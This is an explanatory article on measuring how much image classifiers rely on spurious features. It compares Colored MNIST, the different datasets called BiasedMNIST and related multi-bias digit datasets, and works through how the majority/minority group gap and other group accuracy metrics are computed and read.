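# Measuring reliance on spurious features in image classifiers: BiasedMNIST, the Background Challenge and the gap between majority and minority groups

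## What is a spurious feature, and why build a dataset to measure reliance on it?

An image classifier is a program trained on pictures that people have labelled, so that it can label new ones. It can reach the right label by using a feature that merely accompanies that label. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) tested this with MNIST, a widely used collection of grey handwritten digits. They gave each of the ten classes of training digits its own colour: zeros were reddish, ones teal and threes a similar blue. After training a small neural network on these digits, they gave all the test digits one colour, and repeated this for each colour in turn. The network's answers followed the colour. Because teal and the blue of the threes are similar, they produced similar patterns of answers.

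Colour is a *spurious feature* here because it is correlated with the label in the training data but does not define it. The digit's shape does define the label, so it is the *core feature*. *Standard training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model parameters with the lowest average error over the training examples, and a rule based on colour can lower that average about as well as a rule based on shape. *Reliance*, or dependence, is the extent to which a model's output changes when a spurious feature changes and everything else stays the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) formally define the case of no reliance in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if the feature had taken the value z. A predictor f has no reliance on the feature if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values z and z′.

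Experimenters often look for reliance by sorting images into groups. For a single spurious feature, the *majority group* contains images whose feature value was paired with their class in training, and the *minority group* contains the rest. If zeros were paired with red, a red zero is in the majority group and a green zero is in the minority group. Experimenters can also make a separate group for each combination of label and spurious feature. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's lowest accuracy on any of these groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A network with standard training had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a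 worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

Researchers define "spurious" in different ways. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) applies it to any feature that predicts the label without a causal relation to it. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a correlated feature becomes spurious only when the classifier picks it up, whereas *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses a separate word, "shortcut", for that case. Bell and Wang (2024) read 65 papers for *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* and found very few with a formal causal definition. Most judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, held up on new data, matched what a person would use, or did harm. The first three tests agree on the colour of a digit but may disagree on the scenery behind an animal, since people use context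 too. For measuring reliance, it works best to call colour spurious in the coloured digits whether or not any network uses it. If a feature were spurious only when a model used it, the model would rely on its spurious features by definition.

### Three claims

A statement such as "the classifier has a background bias" can mean that the background is correlated with the label in the data, that the model encodes the background, or that the model's output depends on the background. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

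A model encodes a feature when its internal activations contain information about that feature. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover the feature from the activations while the model stays fixed. A feature can be encoded without much influence on the model's answer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed this with coloured digits. When colour matched class in 99.5% or 100% of the training images, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. Retraining only the last layer, on images in which colour and class were unrelated, raised it to 80.4% and 77.3% respectively. The frozen layers therefore already contained usable information about shape, but colour had outweighed it in the original last layer.

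Some of that recovery may have little to do with the network having learned the core feature. In a related experiment on images made of two stacked digits, Kirichenko and Izmailov's group trained a network only on the easy upper digit, a zero or a one, and then retrained the last layer to tell sevens from nines in the lower half. The retrained network reached 92.5% accuracy, so features learned for one pair of digits are evidently fairly useful for distinguishing another.

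A spurious feature can also be easy to decode from a model that relies on it little. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that retraining the last layer changes how much the spurious attribute contributes to the output, but not how easily it can be decoded. A probe would therefore return the same result for two models that rely on the attribute to very different degrees. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies the same caution to language models.

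*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures correlation, encoding and dependence side by side. Its spurious features are traces, invisible to people, that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels. It measures correlation with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and encoding with a linear probe. To measure dependence, it classifies each test image by its nearest neighbours among labelled images, reprocessing those neighbours so that either the right class or the wrong classes share the test image's compression. Dependence is the difference in accuracy between the two arrangements. When the link between compression and class in the training data was strengthened, encoding and dependence both rose. In a second experiment, with camera settings and captioned web images, stronger correlation again brought more dependence, but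 the probe results were less conclusive.

### Why natural datasets leave dependence open

Classifiers are usually tested on a random part of the dataset held back from training. That part contains the same correlations as the rest, so the test can't show which of several successful rules a classifier has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, and moons also covered fewer white pixels. Rules based on shape, pixel count or location would all pass a test on held-back pictures. When the experimenters moved the objects, their network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had used location.

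Measuring reliance on a spurious feature in natural photographs requires knowing which feature to vary. Few datasets label their spurious features, and Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, consider it unrealistic to annotate every source of bias in a task such as answering questions about images. Labelling the obvious candidates may not be enough. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), networks trained on face photographs were perfectly accurate on data where the labelled cues all agreed, yet none of the three cues studied was enough to explain that accuracy. The networks probably used another cue that nobody had labelled.

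Natural features are also entangled, so removing one can change another. When Kim's group tried to remove age information from a network that classified gender, the gain was much smaller than when they removed digit colour. They attributed this to age and gender not being fully independent in faces, so that removing one removes part of the other. Similarly, the feeders that appear with hummingbirds in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, have parts that imitate flowers, and flowers also appear with bees, so erasing a feeder changes more than one cue.

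In natural data, researchers can at best estimate the strength of the correlation. Stojnić's group obtained a Cramér's V of 0.047 between compression and class in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. They say the values are hard to interpret on their own and rely on the comparison. Models trained on the larger version were indeed more sensitive to compression, but the two sets of models also differed slightly in training.

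Even complete labels would not be enough to show that a model ignores a feature Z. Veitch and colleagues prove that when the label determines the image, as with digits, a predictor that does not rely on Z must give outputs that are independent of Z within each class. We can check this by comparing a model's outputs on red zeros and green zeros, but a model can pass the check and still rely on colour. Suppose that in a two-class task, recolouring the images changed a tenth of the answers in each class from right to wrong and another tenth from wrong to right. The error rate within each class would stay the same, although a fifth of the answers depended on colour. Comparing distributions of outputs cannot rule out such changes on single images, which Veitch and colleagues regard as a fundamental limit of observational data.

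### Colored MNIST

These difficulties are a reason to add the spurious feature deliberately. Kim and colleagues assigned each digit class a mean colour and drew the colour of each training image from a normal distribution around that mean. They used variances from 0.02 to 0.05 in steps of 0.005, and a smaller variance made colour a more reliable predictor of the digit. For each test image they picked one of the ten mean colours at random, so colour did not help identify the digit. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) describes a later version of this scheme, in which colour matches the digit perfectly when the standard deviation is zero.

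In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky and colleagues turned MNIST into a two-class task. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that used only shape could score at most 75%. They coloured each image red or green, with one colour paired with each label. The colour didn't match the final label in 20% of images in one training set, 10% in a second and 90% in the test set.

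| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

A rule that used colour alone would score 80% and 90% on the two training sets and 10% on the test set, so the model with standard training behaved almost as if it used only colour. Invariant risk minimisation is a *debiasing method*, a training procedure meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. It looks for a rule that works equally well in both training sets, and it closed most of the gap in test accuracy between the standard model and the greyscale model.

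In Kim's version, shape identifies every digit, so a network that relies on colour does so because colour is easier to extract. In Arjovsky's, colour predicts the label better than shape does throughout training, so a procedure that minimises training error should use it. Among later versions, Kirichenko's has five classes, each a pair of digits, and *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) keeps only red 0s and green 1s. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) makes colour the stable feature and shape the unstable one in some runs, and finds the clearest failures of Arjovsky's method there. Shrestha and colleagues complain that papers report results on "Colored MNIST" without using the same task, which makes the methods hard to compare.

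A single planted colour also came to seem too easy a test. Anyone who knows that colour is the problem can remove it by converting the images to greyscale, and Kim's debiased network performed about as well as one trained on greyscale images, slightly better in most runs. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports a coloured MNIST on which invariant risk minimisation did no better than standard training, while the greyscale model performed well. Colour is also an unusual cue. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* trained three kinds of network on simple drawn shapes whose colour, scale, shape and orientation all predicted the label equally well, and all three relied overwhelmingly on colour. Success against colour may therefore be weak evidence of success against position or texture.

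Shrestha's group objected mainly that Colored MNIST has only one *bias variable*, their term for a factor tied to the label, while real images have many. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, call it "over-simplistic" because it lacks the complex backgrounds of photographs. BiasedMNIST addresses the first problem by planting several correlations in each digit image, and the Background Challenge addresses the second by recombining the objects and backgrounds of real photographs. Researchers still use Colored MNIST despite these objections, for instance in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025).

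### Planting a correlation or changing the test image

This work has produced two experimental designs. In the first, the experimenter plants a correlation in the training data, trains a model, and tests it on images that break the correlation. Spawrious does this with generated photographs of four dog breeds. In its simpler tasks, 97% of each breed's images in one training set show a background that no other breed shares, as do 87% in another. In the test images, each breed appears on a background that belonged to a different breed in training.

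Planting a spurious correlation is a good way to establish causes, because the experimenter can train the same network at several correlation strengths and attribute the differences to the correlation. Kirichenko's network had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5% with no correlation between colour and class, 85.1% when colour matched class in 80% of training images, 66.0% at 90% and 40.8% at 95%. Which classes are paired with which features also matters. Spawrious has an easy and a hard version with identical percentages, which differ only in which breed goes with which background, and a small network with standard training scored 72.2% on one and 65.7% on the other.

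The results describe a way of training on that particular data. They don't show whether a finished model trained on ordinary photographs relies on the same cue. Low accuracy on the rare combinations also doesn't prove that a model learned the planted correlation. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on the usual images, with birds and backgrounds matched 95% of the time, and another on birds against plain grey. On ordinary Waterbirds test images, the first had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% and the second 75.2%, although the second had seen no scenery while learning the task. The second network's low accuracy could come from unfamiliar background clutter or from biases left over from earlier training on ImageNet.

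The second design takes a trained model and changes one factor in the test images. It needs no access to the training data and comes closer to the definition of reliance. When Kirichenko's group replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the worst-group accuracy of the first of those two networks rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, so the backgrounds had been affecting its predictions. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes a variant in which two cues conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People almost always classified these images by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet showed a texture bias of 57.1% to 82.8%, depending on their architecture. These tests show which cue a network follows when the two conflict, but they don't measure how much its output would change if only the texture changed.

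Changing the test image cannot explain where a dependence came from, and the result is only as reliable as the edit. Kirichenko and colleagues ran into the second problem when they blacked out the upper half of their stacked-digit images to remove the spurious digit. A one has fewer white pixels than a zero, so a network that has learned to tell them apart may treat the black half as a one. Synthetic data allow a cleaner edit, because the program that coloured a digit red can produce the same digit in green.

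## How is BiasedMNIST built, and which datasets go by that name?

At least three datasets share the name "Biased MNIST", and they differ in the number and strength of their correlations. The oldest comes from *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (Bahng, Chun and colleagues, 2020). It gives each digit class its own background colour, which matches the class in 99% to 99.9% of the training images. This is a form of Colored MNIST, with the colour behind the digit instead of on it. Both names appear in the Ecosyste.ms description of the project's code, which lists the dataset as "Biased MNIST" beside a file named colour_mnist.py. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) calls the same dataset Colored MNIST.

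The other two datasets come from Shrestha's group and contain several bias variables each. In the first, presented at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2022, each image has a 3×3 grid with the digit in one cell. For *OccamNets*, presented at ECCV later that year, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan built a larger version with a 5×5 grid to test their own network architecture.

| | Bahng's version | 3×3 version (WACV) | 5×5 version (ECCV) |
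|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bias variables | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| On the digit | none | colour, position | colour, size |
| On the background | colour | colour, texture, texture colour | texture, texture colour |
| Beside the digit | none | shapes, colour of the shapes | letters, colour of the letters |
| Usual strength in training | 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.7 | 0.95 |

The spelling doesn't show which dataset a paper means. The US National Science Foundation's public repository lists the ECCV dataset as *BiasedMNIST*, while the ECCV paper mostly uses "Biased MNIST". The oldest meaning is also still in use. Sarridis (2025), in *BAdd*, describes "Biased-MNIST" as a dataset with a strong association between colour and digit, which fits Bahng's single-colour dataset best because it mentions no other variables. Readers comparing accuracies on "Biased MNIST" therefore need to check how many bias variables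 each dataset has and how strong the correlation is.

### The 3×3 version and the meaning of p_bias

The 3×3 version has seven labelled variables, so an experimenter can give a debiasing method the labels for one, withhold the other six, and see whether the method corrects only for the one it was given. A dataset with a single bias variable doesn't allow this test.

Each variable has ten possible values, one paired with each digit class. An image gets the value paired with its class with probability *p_bias*, and each of the other nine values with probability (1 − p_bias)/9. With p_bias at 0.7, 70% of the images of a digit have the paired value and about 3.3% have each of the others. At 0.1, all ten values are equally likely, so the variable carries no information about the digit. At zero it would still carry some, because seeing a value would rule out the digit paired with it.

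Shrestha and colleagues give an example in which most 1s are green on a purple background and most 2s are red on a green background. Green therefore suggests a 1 when it is the colour of the digit and a 2 when it is the colour of the background. Detecting green somewhere in the image is not enough to tell the two digits apart, so a network must link each colour to a part of the image to use the colours fully.

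Digit position doesn't quite fit the scheme, because there are ten digits and a 3×3 grid has only nine cells. If each position is a single cell, at least two digits must share the same usual position, so position can't identify every digit the way colour can.

The experimenter can set p_bias separately for each variable, but Shrestha's group used 0.7 for all seven variables in their main experiments and 0.95 for all six in the 5×5 version. Equal values make the variables easier to compare. If a network relies more on texture than on letters, the reason must be how easily it picks up each cue, because both were equally good predictors in the training data.

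### Building one image in the 5×5 version

The larger version keeps digit colour, texture and texture colour from its predecessor. Letters replace the simple shapes, digit size is new, and the separate background colour is gone. One training image comes about in five steps:

1. Take a handwritten digit from MNIST, for example a 1. Its class is the label, and nothing in the later steps changes it.
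2. Draw a value for each of the six bias variables. With probability 0.95 this is the value paired with 1, and otherwise it is one of the other nine.
3. Fill an image of 160×160 pixels with the chosen background texture in its chosen colour.
4. Scale the digit to the chosen size, which Shrestha and colleagues measure by the number of grid cells it occupies, give it the chosen colour and place it in the grid.
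5. Add the chosen letter in its chosen colour.

In their example, 95% of the 1s are red and 95% appear with the letter "a", which need not be red itself. Digit colour and letter are drawn separately, so a 1 can be red but appear with a different letter. That image is in the majority group for digit colour and the minority group for letter. Each image therefore has a separate majority or minority status for each variable.

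The training set has 50,000 images, and the validation and test sets have 10,000 each. For the validation and test images, p_bias is 0.1 in the second step, so no variable helps to identify the digit. Shrestha and colleagues use the validation set to choose training settings such as the strength of a debiasing penalty, so they tune on images with the same lack of correlation as the test set. In the WACV paper, the same group had called it unrealistic to assume such access to the test distribution, since a developer may not know which correlations will break after training.

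The ECCV paper lists six variables, but some users count position as a seventh. They may have carried it over from the 3×3 version, where it was one of the planted variables. Readers can check whether position is planted in a given copy of the data by reading the generating code or by tabulating the digit's position against its class in the training images.

Such a table might show some correlation even if nobody introduced one deliberately. Digit size is correlated with class, and a large digit fits into fewer places in the grid than a small one. If the program picks at random among the places where the digit fits, classes with large digits will cover a narrower range of positions. To study position separately from size, an experimenter would then have to compare digits of the same size.

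### How many images are aligned?

An image is *aligned* for a variable when it has the value paired with its class. The p_bias of 0.95 applies to each variable separately, so it doesn't determine how many images are aligned for all six. If a single draw decided all six variables together, 95% of the training images would be aligned for all six and 5% for none. With the same p_bias, only 70% would be aligned for all six if no image were misaligned for more than one variable.

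The natural reading of the ECCV description is that the program draws each variable independently, as the remark about the letter "a" suggests, although Shrestha and colleagues don't say so outright. On that assumption, the expected number of images with exactly k aligned variables, in a set of N images, is

N × C(6, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(6 − k),

where p is p_bias and C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables out of six. For the training and test sets this gives:

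| Aligned variables | Training images (of 50,000) | Test images (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36,755 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 11,607 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1,527 | 12 |
| 3 | 107 | 146 |
| 2 | 4 | 984 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3,543 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 5,314 |

About 73.5% of the training images (0.95⁶), or about 36,750, have all six variables aligned. In the test set, each variable is aligned in about 1,000 images, but practically no image has all six aligned. Training images have 5.7 aligned variables on average, compared with 0.6 for test images. More than half of the test images have no aligned variables, and the training set almost certainly contains no such images.

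The images that break one pairing mostly keep the others. About 2,500 training images have a digit colour that doesn't match their class, but in about 1,930 of these the other five variables all match it. A network can therefore classify most of these images correctly from size, texture or letters, without using the digit's shape.

In Shrestha's earlier version, seven independent bias variables each match the digit with probability 0.7, so 91.8% of training images break at least one pairing. In the 5×5 version, 26.5% do. The earlier version has more bias variables, but it also gives a network far more evidence that each one can fail to predict the digit.

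### Why the number of groups explodes

Many debiasing methods need the training images sorted into groups. For the 5×5 version, Shrestha and colleagues put two images in the same group only if they have the same class and the same value for every bias variable. With ten classes and six variables that each take ten values, there are 10 × 10⁶, or ten million, possible groups for 50,000 images. By the same definition, Waterbirds has four groups, from two classes and two backgrounds.

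In the WACV paper, Shrestha and colleagues give the number of groups as 10 to the power of the number of bias variables. This formula omits the class, although their definition of a group includes it. Including the class multiplies the total by ten, so the 3×3 version has 100 million possible groups if each of its seven bias variables takes ten values.

Nearly all of these groups are empty. With independent draws and classes of equal size, only about 2,100 of the ten million groups in the 5×5 version would contain training images. Ten groups, one for each class, would hold the fully aligned images, with about 3,700 each. Another 540 would hold the images that break a single pairing, with about 21 each. Almost all the rest would contain one image.

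This matters for methods such as group upweighting, which gives images from rare groups more weight. In its basic form, it divides each image's weight by the size of its group, so every occupied group has the same total weight. This rule balances four groups sensibly, but in the 5×5 version the 36,750 fully aligned images would receive only about 0.5% of the total weight. The roughly 1,500 images that break exactly two pairings would receive more than two thirds, although they make up only 3% of the training set.

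Other methods are hard to apply when a dataset has many groups. Invariant risk minimisation needs images from different groups or environments in each training step. Shrestha and colleagues could draw from all four groups of a face dataset each time, but the 3×3 version of BiasedMNIST had more groups than a training step had images, so they drew from 16 randomly chosen groups instead. They suspect that the number of groups is also why they had trouble training group DRO, a method that concentrates on the groups with the highest loss, on the 5×5 version.

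Worst-group accuracy also stops being useful. If 10,000 test images fall at random into ten million groups, only about five pairs of images will share a group. Almost every occupied group then has a single image, so its accuracy is either 0% or 100%. One mistake is normally enough to bring worst-group accuracy to zero, so the measure can't distinguish a nearly perfect model from a poor one. Splitting the test set by one variable at a time avoids this, because each split leaves about 1,000 images in the majority group and 9,000 in the minority group.

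### Multi-Color MNIST and multi-bias MNIST

Two other datasets from 2022 also plant more than one correlation in MNIST. Li and colleagues built one of them, Multi-Color MNIST, because they also objected to having a single bias variable. As an example of several biases, they cite earlier work in which gender classifiers depended on lipstick, eyebrow thickness and nose width. Each image in Multi-Color MNIST has one background colour on the left and another on the right, and both are correlated with the digit. In the main experiment, the left colour matches the class in 99% of the training images and the right colour in 95%.

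If the two colours vary independently, both are aligned with the correct digit in 94.05% of the training images. Only the left colour is aligned in 4.95%, and only the right in 0.95%. Neither is aligned in the remaining 0.05%, or five images in 10,000. An experimenter can thus see whether a debiasing method removes reliance on the stronger cue but not the weaker one.

Shrestha's datasets give different kinds of feature the same strength, which helps to show what kind of cue a network prefers. Multi-Color MNIST, from Li's group, uses two features of the same kind with different strengths, which helps to show how much the strength matters. The 3×3 version could in principle do both, since its p_bias can be adjusted for each variable.

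Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient*, argue that the 3×3 version is still too simple because its distracting shapes are artificial patterns such as straight lines and triangles. Their multi-bias MNIST combines the digit with a handwritten letter, a Japanese character and a picture of a piece of clothing, all taken from existing image collections. The seven bias variables are the identities of the three added objects and the colours of all four. The images are 56×56 pixels, just enough for four MNIST-sized pictures, with 55,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

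Ahn and colleagues say they add each correlation independently. They measure its strength by ρ, the share of images that break the pairing. A ρ of 10% therefore corresponds to a p_bias of 0.9, and their unbiased test set has a ρ of 90%. Li's group instead reports the share of aligned images, so a reader who confuses the two conventions would mistake the strongest setting for the weakest.

Ahn and colleagues set ρ, the share of images that break each pairing, to 10%, 20% and 30%, because smaller values would have left too few images that contradict the correlations for a network to learn from. These shares are much higher than in their single-colour experiments, where 0.5% to 5% of images broke the pairing. The rarest images break all seven pairings, which happens with probability ρ⁷. The expected number of such images among the 55,000 in the training set is about 12 when ρ is 30% and 0.006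 when ρ is 10%.

"Unbiased accuracy" also means different things across these datasets. On the test sets of the 5×5 version and multi-bias MNIST, a classifier that used only digit colour would be right 10% of the time, the same as guessing. Li and colleagues average the accuracies on the four combinations of aligned and conflicting colours. A classifier that used only the left colour would score 100% on two of the combinations and 0% on the other two, so its unbiased accuracy would be 50%.

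## How is the gap between majority and minority groups computed and read?

The *group gap* for a bias variable is a network's accuracy on the majority group minus its accuracy on the minority group. In BiasedMNIST, an experimenter can compute the gap for all six bias variables from one run of a trained network on the test set, by grouping the same predictions by digit colour, then by texture, by letter and so on.

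Shrestha's group calls this number the "majority/minority difference" in the WACV paper and the "majority/minority group discrepancy" in the ECCV paper. Both papers shorten it to MMD, which elsewhere in machine learning usually means maximum mean discrepancy, an unrelated statistic for comparing two probability distributions. That statistic is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of any function from a given family.

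The majority group is the majority in the training data, but makes up only about a tenth of the images in the unbiased test set. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) uses "minority group" more narrowly, for the single combination of class and feature with the fewest training images, such as blond men in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For digit colour, the minority group instead includes all ten digits in all their unpaired colours.

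### The link with overall accuracy

The two groups together make up the whole test set, so overall accuracy is the average of the two group accuracies, weighted by size. If Acc is overall accuracy, maj is majority accuracy and min is minority accuracy, then on the unbiased test set

Acc = 0.1 × maj + 0.9 × min.

Since min = maj − gap, this becomes Acc = maj − 0.9 × gap, and therefore

gap = (maj − Acc) / 0.9.

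If the majority group has some other share s of the test images, 1 − s replaces 0.9.

The ECCV paper by Shrestha and colleagues reports majority and minority accuracies for ResNet-18, a common image network, with standard training, and for OccamResNet, a variant designed to use fewer layers and fewer parts of the image. Overall accuracy was 36.8% for ResNet-18 and 65.0% for OccamResNet. The gaps and weighted averages below are calculated from the paper's figures.

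| Bias variable | ResNet-18, maj / min | Gap | Weighted average | OccamResNet, maj / min | Gap | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit size | 87.2 / 31.3 | 55.9 | 36.9 | 94.6 / 61.7 | 32.9 | 65.0 |
| Digit colour | 78.5 / 32.1 | 46.4 | 36.7 | 96.3 / 61.5 | 34.8 | 65.0 |
| Texture | 76.1 / 32.4 | 43.7 | 36.8 | 81.6 / 63.1 | 18.5 | 65.0 |
| Texture colour | 41.9 / 36.3 | 5.6 | 36.9 | 66.8 / 64.8 | 2.0 | 65.0 |
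| Letter | 46.7 / 35.7 | 11.0 | 36.8 | 64.7 / 65.1 | −0.4 | 65.1 |
| Letter colour | 45.7 / 35.9 | 9.8 | 36.9 | 64.7 / 65.1 | −0.4 | 65.1 |

Every weighted average is within about 0.1 points of the overall accuracy, which is as close as rounding allows. The formula also gives the gap from the majority and overall accuracies. For letters and ResNet-18, (46.7 − 36.8) / 0.9 gives 11.0, the same as subtracting the minority accuracy, 35.7, from 46.7.

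Minority accuracy adds little once overall accuracy is known, because it always equals overall accuracy minus a tenth of the gap. For ResNet-18, it stays between 31.3% and 36.3%, while majority accuracy ranges from 41.9% to 87.2%. The differences between variables therefore come almost entirely from majority accuracy.

The formula also limits how large the gap can be. Majority accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a network with an overall accuracy of 36.8% can have a gap of at most 70.2 points, and one at 65.0% can have at most 38.9. A network that classified by digit colour alone would have an overall accuracy of 10% and a gap of 100 points for colour.

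The identity holds only if all three accuracies weight the images in the same way. In the WACV paper, the weighted averages for standard training are between 42.1% and 42.4%, slightly above the reported unbiased accuracy of 42.0%. This is probably because the paper defines unbiased accuracy as a mean over equally weighted groups, while its majority and minority accuracies seem to count every image equally. The two weightings differ because MNIST does not have equal numbers of each digit.

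One debiasing run makes this explanation more convincing. Shrestha's group trained Kim's method with labels for five bias variables and reported an unbiased accuracy of 10.0%, but the weighted averages for all seven variables are between 11.3% and 11.4%. Of MNIST's 10,000 test digits, 1,135 are ones, so a network that classified every digit as a 1 would score 11.35% if each image counted equally and 10% if each class did.

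### What the table shows about each variable

Shrestha and colleagues call the variables with large gaps the most challenging spurious factors, and they rank digit size and digit colour highest. They conclude that OccamResNet is especially good at ignoring the letters and their colours, and that it relies less on size and colour "to some extent". They also tested OccamResNet and ResNet-18 with Predictive Group Invariance (PGI), a debiasing method that encourages similar predictions on easy and hard groups within a class. With and without PGI, OccamResNet had gaps of no more than about one point for letters and letter colour, while ResNet-18 had gaps of 7.9 to 20.7 points.

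ResNet-18's overall accuracy of 36.8% shows that it does badly when the correlations disappear. But six variables changed at once, and overall accuracy doesn't show which of them are responsible. The gap for each variable separates their effects. If the network did as well on digits of an unpaired size as it does on the others, its overall accuracy would be 87.2%. The corresponding figure for texture colour is only 41.9%, so digit size is a much more likely source of the errors.

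These six differences overlap. For ResNet-18, the amounts by which majority accuracy exceeds overall accuracy add up to 155 points, but the network's overall error is only 63.2 points, so the same mistakes must count towards several gaps.

The conclusion about letters is well supported for ResNet-18 with standard training. With about 1,000 images in the majority group and accuracies like these, the choice of test images alone gives a gap a standard error of roughly 1.6 points. ResNet-18's gap of 11.0 is far larger than that, while OccamResNet's gaps of −0.4 for letters and 2.0 for texture colour are not clearly different from zero. The run of Kim's method that apparently classified every digit as a 1 suggests a similar level of noise, since its gaps ranged from −1.5 to 1.8 even though such a network's output would not depend on the image.

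The conclusion about digit colour is harder to interpret. OccamResNet's gap is 11.6 points smaller than ResNet-18's because its minority accuracy is 29.4 points higher, while its majority accuracy is 17.8 points higher. OccamResNet's gap of 34.8 points is also close to 38.9, the largest gap possible for a network with its overall accuracy, whereas ResNet-18's gap of 46.4 is well below its maximum of 70.2.

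A gap can also grow while a network improves. Adding PGI to ResNet-18 raised overall accuracy from 36.8% to 48.6%. For letters, majority accuracy rose from 46.7% to 67.2% and minority accuracy from 35.7% to 46.5%, so the gap nearly doubled, from 11.0 to 20.7 points. Overall accuracy doesn't show this change, and a reader who saw only the gap might think the network had become worse at recognising digits.

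### Other group measures on the same example

Suppose two networks are trained to distinguish 0s from 1s. The training set has equal numbers of each digit, but 90% of the 0s are red and 90% of the 1s are green. The unbiased test set has equal numbers of images for each of the four combinations of digit and colour. Network A is much less accurate on green 0s and red 1s than on the other two groups. Network B is less accurate on 1s than on 0s, whatever their colour.

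| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on red 0s (majority) | 98% | 98% |
| Accuracy on green 1s (majority) | 96% | 60% |
| Accuracy on green 0s (minority) | 70% | 98% |
| Accuracy on red 1s (minority) | 50% | 60% |
| **Group gap** | 97 − 60 = 37 points | 79 − 79 = 0 points |
| **Mean per-group accuracy** | 78.5% | 79% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | 50% | 60% |
| **Best group minus worst group** | 48 points | 38 points |
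| **Accuracy on a test set like the training data** | 93.3% | 79% |
| **Biased minus unbiased accuracy** | 14.8 points | 0 points |

*Mean per-group accuracy* gives all four combinations equal weight. It is nearly the same for the two networks, so it doesn't show whether a network has difficulty with mismatched colours or with 1s. It is more informative than plain accuracy on biased data, which the majority groups dominate. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) uses it as the main measure for this reason. In the symmetric versions of the study's training sets, each of the two minority groups has 1% of the images. A classifier that followed the spurious feature alone would score 98% on such data, but its mean per-group accuracy would be 50% and its worst-group accuracy 0%.

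*Worst-group accuracy* shows that network A does especially badly on red 1s. The group gap doesn't show this, because it pools red 1s with green 0s. But worst-group accuracy is also low for network B, whose accuracy doesn't change with colour, because 1s are harder to classify. *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation* (2022) calls the difference between the best and worst groups' accuracy "accuracy disparity", and this is also large for network B. The group gap is zero for network B, because both digits contribute equally to the majority and minority groups and the difficulty of 1s cancels out.

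The worst group can differ between methods. When Le and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, Group DRO was 88.7% accurate on blond men, the rarest group in training, but its worst group was women who were not blond, at 86.7%. Very small groups are a problem for this measure, as they are in BiasedMNIST. In most of Delzer and Bender's experiments, each minority group had only two validation images.

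The drop from *biased to unbiased test accuracy* can be computed without group labels once the two test sets exist. With a single bias variable, the drop equals the group gap multiplied by the difference in the majority group's share between the two test sets. In the example, that is (0.9 − 0.5) × 37 = 14.8 points. If the biased test set had a stronger correlation, the same network would show a larger drop but the same group gap. When several variables change between the test sets, the drop combines their effects, and only computing a separate gap for each variable can help separate them.

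Le and colleagues call a version of this drop the unbiased accuracy gap. For gender, their network with standard training dropped 7.0 points and had a worst-group accuracy of 48.5%. The drop looks small because the unbiased average also includes the other three groups.

Shrestha's group put two of these measures into one formula, which weights each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training data raised to a power α:

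Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α Acc_g / Σ p_g^α,

where p_g is the share of group g and Acc_g its accuracy. At α = 0 all groups count equally, which gives mean per-group accuracy, or 78.5% for network A. At α = 1 they count in proportion to the training data, which gives 93.3%. At α = −1 the correlation is reversed, and network A scores 63.7%. Network B scores 79% in all three cases. Shrestha and colleagues used the formula to choose training settings under different assumptions about the test data.

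### From a large gap to strong reliance

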